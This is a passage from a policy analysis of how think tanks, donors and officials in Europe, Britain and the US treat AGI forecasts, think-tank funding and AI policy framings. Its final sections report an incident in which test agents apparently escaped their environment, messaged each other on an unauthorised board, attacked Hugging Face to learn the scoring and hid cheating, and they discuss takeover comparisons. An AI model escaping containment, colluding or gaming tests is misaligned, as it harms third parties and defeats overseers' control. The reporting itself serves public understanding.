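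Negele and colleagues explain the strengths and weaknesses of each group. Company leaders have an incentive to be optimistic, but they see the next models before anyone else and were comparatively accurate about past jumps in ability. Academic researchers have less to gain, but progress has repeatedly surprised them, and they answer similar questions inconsistently. On Metaculus, the median forecast in 2020 was that AGI was about 50 years away, so forecasters there have since changed their estimates greatly.

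The paper then considers whether anything would stop progress before AGI. Developers were increasing the computing power used to train leading models about fivefold a year. Better methods were halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together, these give roughly fourteenfold annual growth in effective compute, close to the paper's figure of fifteenfold. The paper also examines shortages of data, electricity and investment, and finds that each could slow progress but none clearly rules out AGI in the near term.

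The paper concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with some chance of an earlier arrival, but doesn't claim that it is likely by any particular date. It argues that European governments should treat AGI as "a serious planning scenario", using the uncertainty about the date to justify a conditional plan.

The window depends more on people's judgements than on explicit models. In Epoch's summary of the models, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only 27 per cent, and the median falls between 2080 and 2090. Some of the apparent agreement among the judgements also comes from double counting, since both Todd's survey and Epoch's include Metaculus and a forecasting group called Samotsvety.

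However, some of the paper's evidence has since moved towards shorter timelines. The paper cited METR's finding that the length of software task AI can complete had doubled every seven months. At that rate, AI that could complete one-hour tasks in February 2025 would have progressed to tasks of about 3.6 hours by March 2026. METR's result for that month was at least 16 hours. This covers one kind of work and doesn't prove that AGI will come early in the window, but an updated review would have to consider it.

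The authors find Europe badly prepared. Its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, it hosted only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its officials had little ability to follow progress at the frontier. The paper's main recommendation is for the Commission president to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" that would answer three questions:

- How can Europe profit from AGI without giving up control over its own affairs?
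- What should governments and the public do to be ready if AGI changes society quickly?
- What can Europe do to keep the world stable and secure, and to spread the gains from AGI widely?

The model is the report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered to von der Leyen in September 2024. She had asked for it a year earlier, and it has shaped debate in Brussels ever since. A report with similar backing could include information from governments and companies that a think tank could not get, and the Commission would find it awkward to ignore. It would also have to give a written estimate of when AGI will arrive, with sources, which would be an improvement on the budget speech.

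But Draghi's report also shows how little such a report can achieve by itself. A year after its publication, the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, counted only about one in nine of the report's 383 recommendations as fully implemented. If von der Leyen requested an AGI report in January 2027 and it took as long as Draghi's, it would appear in early 2028. That is soon enough for people who expect AGI in the 2030s, but anyone who took her own forecast literally in 2025 would have thought it far too late.

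### European institutes that begin with something else

Other European think tanks have advised on AI without centring their arguments on AGI. In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), the economist Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, asked whether the EU needed to match American spending on the largest models. He thought European companies could do well by building specialised products on models that others had paid to develop.

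If AI improves gradually and several companies sell similar models, this strategy is much cheaper than trying to catch up. It becomes risky if Negele and colleagues are right about a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the countries that build AGI decide who may use it and on what terms. The disagreement is partly about how much AI will add to the economy. Negele and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected AI to add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while others predicted growth of more than 10 per cent a year. An official who believes Acemoglu has little reason to pay for a European frontier model.

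The Berlin think tank interface questioned the EU's plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. Its paper *Built for Purpose?* (2025) begins with who would use the centres and for what. Starting there is a useful check on any argument from AGI, because a government can build a computing centre based on a forecast and then find that it has few customers. CEPS, a Brussels institute, was more interested in a large public programme and set out options for one in *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

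CFG urges the EU to prepare for AGI, but it too has considered what would happen if the AI boom ended. Bengüsu Özcan, who co-wrote the AGI paper, led an earlier scenario study that Negele and colleagues cite for the possibility that slow adoption could make investment in AI dry up.

Von der Leyen's recent announcements draw on both sides of this debate. On 30 November 2026, she and Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint of ten initiatives with goals for 2030. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reports that she wanted AI to reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months, not in years", a goal similar to Bruegel's. She also said Europe would be at the mercy of others if it relied on foreign AI, a concern close to the first of the three questions in the AGI paper.

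Snabe proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent, roughly three times the share Negele and colleagues gave for AI computing. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because European politicians worried about dependence on American technology long before anyone suggested an AGI report. It does suggest that concern about sovereignty can justify many of the same policies as an AGI forecast. A minister can support more computing centres because Washington might cut off access, without having an opinion on whether AGI will arrive by 2030. That fear has some basis, since The Sun Daily reports that US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its newest models in June 2026 over national security concerns.

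### Crisis exercises for European officials

RAND has also brought its games to Europe. It ran three exercises using its Day After method, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Shamir and colleagues published the results in July 2026.

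The crisis involved FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the players' government had funded and publicly supported. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. After that, any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was of little use.

Players lost time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance on the threshold for a crisis. Nobody had assessed which power stations, hospitals or government systems were most exposed either, so players struggled to decide what to protect first. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. A country such as France, where politicians have championed the AI company Mistral, could face the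 same problem.

The officials wanted escalation thresholds, reviews of cyber defences, and faster ways to work with other countries. They saw that a government could demand more information about risks from an AI company in return for funding it or buying its products. They also found that practical instructions for the organisations most exposed to attack worked better than broad public warnings or silence.

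The exercises and their recommendations don't depend on a date for AGI. The scenario only requires FlowGPT to be good at hacking, and the attack on Hugging Face has since shown that real models are. An official who considers AGI a marketing term could still take every recommendation back to the office, so the exercises may have been a better way to reach sceptics than a game that begins with AGI.

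However, as in Two Moonshots, the organisers' choices made one finding almost inevitable. They gave players no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT, and the players concluded that governments need independent technical staff. The conclusion is reasonable, but one of the organisers, AISI, is itself a body of such staff.

RAND has also combined observations from 17 other games, held between October 2025 and February 2026. RAND says they were played in Europe or used European scenarios, so some players may not have been European. Each game presented a future in which advances in AGI "outpace governance" and asked players for immediate and longer-term responses. The synthesis is meant to identify which capabilities and ready-made plans Europe lacks. Every game started from the premise that Europe's governance would fail, so the synthesis can't show that it would.

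### What British ministers and think tanks have said

British ministers also heard from the companies directly. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed.

In a speech that October, Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of a superintelligence. He added that this was unlikely, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that people did not need to lose sleep over it. But he thought the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing anyway. This was much the same kind of conditional planning that RAND would use two years later, and it did not depend on a company's forecast of when AGI would arrive.

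The Government Office for Science considered a wider range of outcomes the same month. Its *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) describes five scenarios for 2030, which it does not present as predictions. In one, a system has become so generally capable that nobody can evaluate it for every use. In another, called "AI Disappoints", progress has been slow and many users have lost interest. Like the organisers of the Ottawa workshop, the British officials included a future in which the companies turn out to be wrong.

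Keir Starmer's government put more emphasis on growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The phrase resembles the "AGI-makers and AGI-takers" of the RAND and CFG paper, which came out 11 months later. Both may be adapting "price maker" and "price taker" from economics. If either borrowed from the other, the think tanks borrowed from the government.

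Little of the advice that three British think tanks have given ministers has to depend on an AGI date. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments around the world, published *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*. It called for the state to reorganise itself around AI, for decades of investment, and for a laboratory named Sentinel to research and test advanced systems. Sentinel would have been more urgent if AGI was close, but a plan to invest over decades fits poorly with an expectation of AGI in 2027.

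The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) concentrates on extreme risks. Its *AI incident reporting* (2024) recommends that the government collect reports of AI failures, as regulators already do for aviation and medicine, so that officials can spot new dangers before they cause a disaster. The proposal doesn't rely on short timelines, because such a system would produce useful information in its first year, though it would matter even more if AI then improved very quickly.

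The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how AI affects people and society, and it focuses the most of the three on systems already in use. For *Under the radar?* (2024), its researchers interviewed 16 experts about how companies and governments test AI models. The report concluded that testing a model in isolation cannot establish that a product is safe, because safety also depends on who uses the product and where. For example, a model could pass every laboratory test for dangerous knowledge and still give hospital patients bad advice.

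These think tanks disagree about which risks deserve attention first, and they could still disagree if they all expected AGI in 2035. The Blair Institute could still want a laboratory, CLTR could want an incident register, and Ada could want tests in hospitals. A government with enough money could do all three.

### When the government has its own experts

Britain did set up something like Sentinel, though the idea was not entirely the Blair Institute's. The government had announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, two months before *A New National Purpose* was published. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. Its researchers test leading models, often before the companies release them.

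A minister who wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a bank therefore has little reason to ask a think tank, because AISI can test the model, while most think tanks would have to rely on what the company has published. Officials can also check companies' forecasts against AISI's results. If a company says its next model will do a month's work unaided, AISI may be able to find out whether the current one can do a day's work.

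But even an excellent test measures a model that already exists. It doesn't show ministers when the next jump in ability will come, and the staff who run the test have no special authority on how much a country should spend preparing for that jump. Civil servants also can't easily campaign for a new law. Think tanks can still help decide what government should do when a model fails a test and which agency should have the power to do it, and they can help identify problems the tests miss. Ada's work on hospitals and other real settings is an example.

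AISI also needs outside critics. Its access to unreleased models has depended largely on the companies' cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also recruits from them, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work on governance at OpenAI. Her experience probably makes the institute better at its job, but former company staff could also bring some of the companies' assumptions about AGI into government, even if no document contains a forecast. A think tank that doesn't need access to the models can question those assumptions more freely.

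Think tanks also run exercises for officials, such as those in Germany, the Netherlands and France. AISI already had the technical expertise, but RAND Europe had a tested format for taking senior officials through a simulated crisis. Much of the content came from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by experts from many countries. Bengio chairs the report and founded Mila, the third partner. His work reached European governments both through the Commission's list of sources, which names him, and through the exercises, where officials had time to discuss what the evidence meant.

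The EU started from the opposite position. The AI Act gives the Commission legal power to demand information about the most capable models, but Negele and colleagues found that European institutions had limited awareness of progress at the frontier. The Commission has begun to bring in more expertise through its AI Office's Expert Forum on Frontier AI. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that the forum's first meeting assessed where the technology was heading and how Europe could secure access to the best models. Von der Leyen also promised in September 2026 to work with Britain and Canada on evaluating advanced AI.

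If that cooperation goes ahead, Commission staff could compare a chief executive's forecast with British test results before putting it in a speech. They would still need someone to collect conflicting forecasts, as Negele and colleagues did. An expert forum could do this as well as a think tank could, provided that the Commission published the forum's estimates and explained which ones it had used.

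## Who pays the think tanks, and does money explain their positions?

A small group of donors who worry about advanced AI pays for much of the think-tank work on AGI. The best known is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and has supported RAND, CSET and CNAS. Published records are good evidence that donors influence which subjects think tanks study and who studies them. They don't show a donor changing a finding, though an outsider would have trouble detecting that.

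### Where the money comes from

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, which gave him a stake in one of the companies whose forecasts these think tanks assess. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally, but a charity that holds the shares will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

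The table lists Open Philanthropy's gifts to CSET and RAND, except for an April 2023 gift to RAND. It draws on notices from Open Philanthropy, CSET and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, including Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launching the think tank |
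| CSET | By early 2021 | $8 million | General support, particularly for work on AI and security |
| CSET | By the end of 2021 | $42 million | Funding CSET through 2025 |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
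| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same purposes as the October 2023 gift |

The three gifts to CSET total $105 million. The Washington Examiner counted $97 million, which matches the sum of the two larger gifts, and reported that CSET had almost no other income at the time. The Hewlett Foundation and a university network also contributed. Good Ventures describes CSET as "incubated by" the 2019 grant.

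RAND depends on these donors much less. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts its revenue for the 2025 financial year at $469.7 million, about 71 per cent of it from US federal agencies. But philanthropy matters more to RAND's AGI work than these figures suggest. RAND pays for its AGI games with operating income and gifts, and it names seven donors: Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, a foundation. Two of the seven are connected to Moskovitz and Tuna. RAND also lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a supporter of the division that houses the AGI centre. RAND doesn't publish how much each donor gave towards the games.

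RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that contributions to RAND as a whole rose from $32.7 million in the 2024 financial year to $96.7 million in 2025. Donors restricted about three quarters of the 2025 money to particular purposes or periods. RAND counts unconditional pledges in the year it receives them, so some of this money may pay for later work. The accounts don't separate AI from RAND's other subjects.

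CNAS says Coefficient Giving made its AI security project possible. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes work on chips, military AI, Chinese decision-making and the danger of people losing control of AI systems.

### Money from companies and for the critics

AI companies seem to give RAND very little directly. Private-sector clients supplied $2.9 million of its 2025 revenue, or less than 1 per cent. RAND's list of clients and donors who gave at least $100,000 includes Microsoft's Dutch business but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The list also includes several funds, such as Fidelity Charitable, that pass on money from people it does not name, so an AI executive could have given through one of them.

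Company money is more visible at other think tanks. Brookings (2026) lists Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as giving between $500,000 and $999,999 each. Brookings does not let corporations give anonymously, but the list does not show whether any of the money supported work on AI.

The free-market Cato Institute received about $1.7 million of its $65 million in operating revenue from companies in its 2025 financial year. Individuals gave 78 per cent, and Cato accepts nothing from governments. Corporate gifts, at under 3 per cent of revenue, are a poor explanation for Cato's support for free markets, even though light regulation would suit many AI companies. More likely, people who already like free markets choose to give to Cato.

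The same could be true of think tanks that criticise the AI industry. A foundation that worries about corporate power has as much reason to support AI Now as Coefficient Giving has to support people who worry about losing control of AI. Readers should therefore ask who paid for AI Now's attack on the "AGI mythology", as they would with RAND's games, but they still have to check the argument in both cases.

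### RAND and Biden's executive order

In late 2023 Politico published several articles about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. One reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October. Section 4 of the order required companies developing certain powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, about RAND's role in the 2023 executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson had answered that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In both accounts, RAND contributed to the order, but they differ on how much. Cruz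 added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This is much better evidence of influence than anything connecting a think tank to the 2025 law on AGI planning.

Cruz's letter is weaker evidence that donors were behind the order. It pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, with the largest gift coming in the month Biden signed the order. But the letter doesn't link that money to the order, because it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for a provision or that RAND changed its position after a gift. In March 2023, a month before the first of that year's gifts, Matheny suggested that the Senate consider a regulatory framework for AI. Open Philanthropy may have given the money largely because of views he already held, although it had also funded CSET while he ran that center.

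Cruz also got some of the connections wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. It was still reasonable to ask about his time on the trust, since he had served on it while RAND was advising on the order. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role, name everyone who had worked on the order, and identify staff paid by other organisations.

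The critics agreed that the influence would benefit large AI companies, but disagreed about how. Cruz thought RAND's ideas led to too much regulation, which would protect established companies from new rivals. The critics in Fortune (2023), which summarised Politico's reporting, feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict the large companies.

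### Fellowships and job changes

Donors also pay for people to work in government. Fortune reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy supports, arranges such placements. Matheny sat on its board, according to Cruz's letter. Some of the gifts to RAND also paid for technology policy training.

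Fellowships help offices that can't afford or find specialists. But a member of Congress may think of a fellow as ordinary staff, without considering who chose and paid for that person. A fair test of the fellowships' influence would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but were turned down. If the first group later introduced many more bills about catastrophic AI risks, the fellowships probably had an effect. Counting fellows can't show this, because offices that already cared about AI were the most likely to want one.

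Other experts move into government while their old employers continue to pay them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other nonprofits. Matheny used it to bring Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his government work, unlike that of the fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded.

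The Washington Examiner also noted that Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep. But Open Philanthropy founded CSET in January 2019, two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so it can't have created CSET to protect that investment. Anthropic also made its request after the policy was in place. Buchanan replied that he followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

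People also move from government to think tanks. Pirate Wires looked up 35 former Biden staff members who had dealt with AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. Some former officials may therefore judge policies they helped write. Industry figures can also enter government without first working at a think tank. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, as key architects of Trump's AI agenda.

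### Can donors change the findings?

The most serious accusation is that a funder could get a think tank to publish something its researchers don't believe. Good evidence of this would be a draft that changed after the funder read it, a contract that let the funder approve the text, or a researcher's account of pressure from their superiors. No such evidence has emerged about the AGI work at RAND, CNAS or CSET.

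RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. It has its reports peer-reviewed, and Matheny told the House science committee that RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest and requires disclosure. These rules make it harder for donors to interfere directly, but they do less about a researcher who softens a conclusion unasked, hoping for another grant. To detect that, someone would have to compare what the same researchers wrote with and without a donor's money.

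### Can donors choose the questions?

There is much better evidence that money affects which topics think tanks study. RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". It uses gifts and its endowment for subjects that are too new or urgent to attract ordinary clients. The AGI games fit that description, since RAND started them itself and no government agency commissioned them. Without the gifts, RAND would probably have run fewer games.

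CSET is a clearer case, because a donor paid to create a think tank devoted to security and emerging technology. Even if every CSET paper were honest, the grant would still have changed what officials read about. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing a think tank's subjects before and after a large grant, or by asking which proposals it dropped for lack of funding. The dropped proposals matter as much as the funded ones, because an official can read hundreds of pages about a Chinese AGI programme without noticing that nobody has studied how nurses use AI.

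Government clients also choose research questions. Defence and security agencies supply much of RAND's income, so its researchers are used to treating new technologies as national security problems. This may help explain why RAND wrote about AGI in those terms, even when private donors paid for the work.

### Do donors pick people who already agree?

Open Philanthropy has openly based grants on its confidence in particular people. It said it made the 2024 gift to RAND because it was impressed with Matheny's past work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House. Matheny could spend the money at his discretion. Open Philanthropy said he also decided that the later gift of $6 million should go to the Technology and Security Policy Center. A donor who trusts the recipient's judgement has little need to interfere. The Washington Examiner accepted that donors often support people who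 already agree with them, but noted the complaint that this makes wealthy people's preferences more prominent.

For example, suppose 20 researchers each write two papers a year, and five of them think governments should prepare urgently for AGI. These five write 10 of the 40 papers, or 25 per cent. A donor then pays for each of the five to hire three assistants who share their views and also write two papers a year each. The group now produces 40 of 70 papers, or about 57 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind, but an official who counts papers will think expert opinion has changed.

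Shared funding should also affect how much weight officials give to agreement between think tanks. Suppose an official puts the chance that AGI needs urgent preparation at 20 per cent, and doubles the odds each time an independent expert says it does. Three such experts would raise the estimate to about 67 per cent. But if one donor chose all three because they already held that view, their agreement might be worth little more than one opinion, which would raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent. The experts could still have good arguments, so the official should read those arguments instead of counting how many experts agree.

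To find out whether donors choose researchers who already agree with them or change researchers' minds, someone would have to record researchers' views before they apply for money, then compare the views of funded and rejected applicants a few years later. If the two groups differed from the start and their views stayed the same, the donor had selected for agreement. If the groups started with similar views and later diverged, the money or the new job had probably changed some minds.

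### CNAS as a test

CNAS has published both a commentary telling policymakers to stop obsessing over AGI and *Superpowers and AGI*, which assumes that AGI is imminent or already here. If Coefficient Giving dictated everything CNAS says about AGI, it probably would not have allowed the commentary.

CNAS credits Coefficient Giving with funding one project, not the whole organisation. A donor could influence the work it pays for without affecting the rest. Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, is on the project's list of experts, but that doesn't prove the grant paid for his report. The project's description also states that leading AI systems are close to overtaking human experts in mathematics, coding and science. A researcher who thought this was hype would be less likely to join, so the project could produce fairly uniform advice without anyone putting pressure on its researchers.

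Stokes's report is also some evidence against donor pressure, because it gives no date for AGI, and a donor who wanted to spread short timelines would have asked for one. But Coefficient Giving may not want to spread short timelines, since a donor worried about AI risks could be quite happy with a careful report that tells governments to prepare.

A better test would search only the reports that Coefficient Giving paid for, looking for conclusions it would clearly dislike, such as that governments should ignore the danger of losing control of AI. Even one or two would be good evidence that the authors were free to disagree. If dozens of reports contained none, the donor might be changing the findings or might have chosen authors who agreed with it, and telling which would require seeing the drafts.

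## Why did officials adopt some framings and not others?

Money may help explain what think tanks write about AGI, but officials choose which parts to use. Officials in Washington have readily treated AI as a contest with China and as a source of cyberattacks. They have agreed to study AGI, as section 1535 of the defence act requires, but unlike the president of the European Commission, they have not adopted any company's date for it. They have also shown little interest in RAND's advice to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning.

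There are at least five possible reasons. Officials may favour ideas that fit the rivalry with China, give an existing agency something to do, or come from their own political side. They may respond to dramatic events, or they may get their ideas from company leaders in person, which leaves think tanks with less to add.

### What political scientists have found

John Kingdon interviewed health and transport specialists in Washington over several years for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. Specialists may keep a proposal ready for years until a crisis or a new administration opens what he called a policy window. The proposals that survive until then tend to be workable and acceptable to the people in power.

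In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), Andrew Rich found that experts have the best chance of changing a policy early in a debate, while officials are still working out what the problem is. Later, politicians mostly use research to support positions they already hold. A think tank can therefore be prominent in a debate without affecting its outcome.

Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe what officials would have done without the think tank. Kingdon also thought that looking for an idea's origin was mostly futile, since every source had an earlier one. An unexpected event helps a little, because researchers can compare what officials said before and after it, with many other things unchanged.

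### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are compatible, and several could be true at once. They still lead to different expectations about what officials will adopt.

| Explanation | What officials should adopt | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Measures that promise to keep America ahead | The same rivalry justifies opposite policies |
| A task for an existing agency | Measures that a particular office can carry out | Officials ignore a workable task for years |
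| Political allegiance | Ideas popular on their own side | Policy changes while the same side is in power |
| Dramatic events | Measures against whatever has just gone wrong | Officials had already acted, or the event changes nothing |
| Company access | What company leaders ask for in person | Leaders get the meeting but not the policy |

### How much does rivalry with China explain?

Export controls provide the best evidence that it matters whether a framing fits the rivalry with China. In a 2025 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Toner described CSET's early research on the machines that make advanced chips. CSET looked for chokepoints, products that China could get from only one or a few suppliers, such as the lithography machines made by a single Dutch company. Restricting these would keep China dependent on American chips. Governments did restrict them, and Toner's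 interviewer counted CSET among the groups whose analysis led to the controls.

Toner said hostility to China was one of the few things people in US policy could agree on, so they could support a measure that hurt China without agreeing on its purpose. The stated purpose of the chip controls then kept changing. Supporters first cited China's military and its human rights abuses, and later its ability to build very advanced AI. By the time of the interview, according to Toner, the White House adviser David Sacks was defining victory as a larger share of the chip market, which would mean selling China more chips.

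Officials have therefore used the same rivalry to justify both withholding chips and selling them. The rivalry helps explain why they present so many AI policies as ways to beat China, but it is much less useful for predicting which policy they will choose. The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project also fits the rivalry well, but the government does not appear to have adopted it.

Think tanks may also write with officials' preferences in mind. Five months after its researchers proposed the Rideout strategy, RAND published a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the path to superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its aim as securing American geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives with some control over its future. The strategy includes much that a cautious reader would want, such as AI safety research, tools to verify agreements and emergency plans.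 But an official who cares mainly about China could use it more easily than Rideout. If think tanks adjust their work in this way, then when they and officials use similar language, it may be because officials influenced them.

### What practitioners believed before the attack

The best evidence of what national-security staff think about AI comes from the IST survey, which closed on 15 July 2026, the day before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' government experience, including retired generals, former under secretaries, diplomats and congressional staff. The rest were mostly academics and technical experts.

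Sixty-three per cent of respondents to IST's survey expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035, with superintelligence about five years after AGI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. IST's press release mistakenly reported the median as 33 per cent of respondents expecting this to happen. Forty per cent thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level.

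Respondents were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Seventy-two per cent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats, 51 per cent chose automated disinformation, and 39 per cent chose humans gradually giving up control to AI systems. Respondents saw the most promise for AI in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. They thought the government's main weaknesses in defending against AI threats were slow responses, inadequate laws and poor coordination with companies.

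The respondents were not a representative sample of officials. IST recruited them through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and paid each $150. About a third of the 350 people invited completed the survey, and 63 per cent of them expected AGI by 2032. If only 30 per cent of the other 239 expected the same, the figure for everyone invited would be about 40 per cent. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. One complained that the national-security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", which suggests that many of the respondents' colleagues would have given later dates.

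The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe, supported the survey and partnered with IST on the project. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The choice of questions could still have affected the answers, and IST always listed the options in the same order, which can make those near the top more popular. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where some may have given the answers they thought IST wanted.

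Even with these limits, the survey is evidence against the idea that American strategies contain no AGI date simply because everyone in government thinks AGI is far away. It also suggests a possible gap between specialists and political leaders. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93 per cent supported mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI, whereas the administration has preferred voluntary ones.

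### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role five days later. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

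Commentators drew very different lessons from the attack. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks the main things missing were an ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that they disobeyed instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. The article, by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, compares fears of AI to exaggerated fears about other technologies.

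An official could therefore have treated the attack as an early sign of AI takeover or as a company's failure to control its product. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, chose the product explanation. In October he said of AI that hacks into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This explanation gave law-enforcement agencies something to do and didn't require him to decide whether the AI was close to AGI.

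### What officials said before and after

The administration was already worried about AI and hacking before July. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring. But the same month he told the Pentagon to bring the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster and to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's January strategy, which put speed first, was still in force.

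Congress and the states reacted to the attack within weeks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, made the briefing request. At this stage, members of both parties wanted to know what had happened, and their questions did not depend on an AGI forecast.

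By October, officials talked much more about companies' responsibility for their own systems. The task force warned AI laboratories that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and he made incident reporting a central priority. As a reason to consider mandatory reports, he cited an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. This incident was far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but it affected the government directly.

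Trump's view of regulation changed much less. At the September accord, JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good". Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he wanted to manage its "bad elements" carefully but opposed "any form of robust regulation". Crowell & Moring regard the accord as a move towards lighter oversight after June, though the administration may have intended it to supplement the earlier system.

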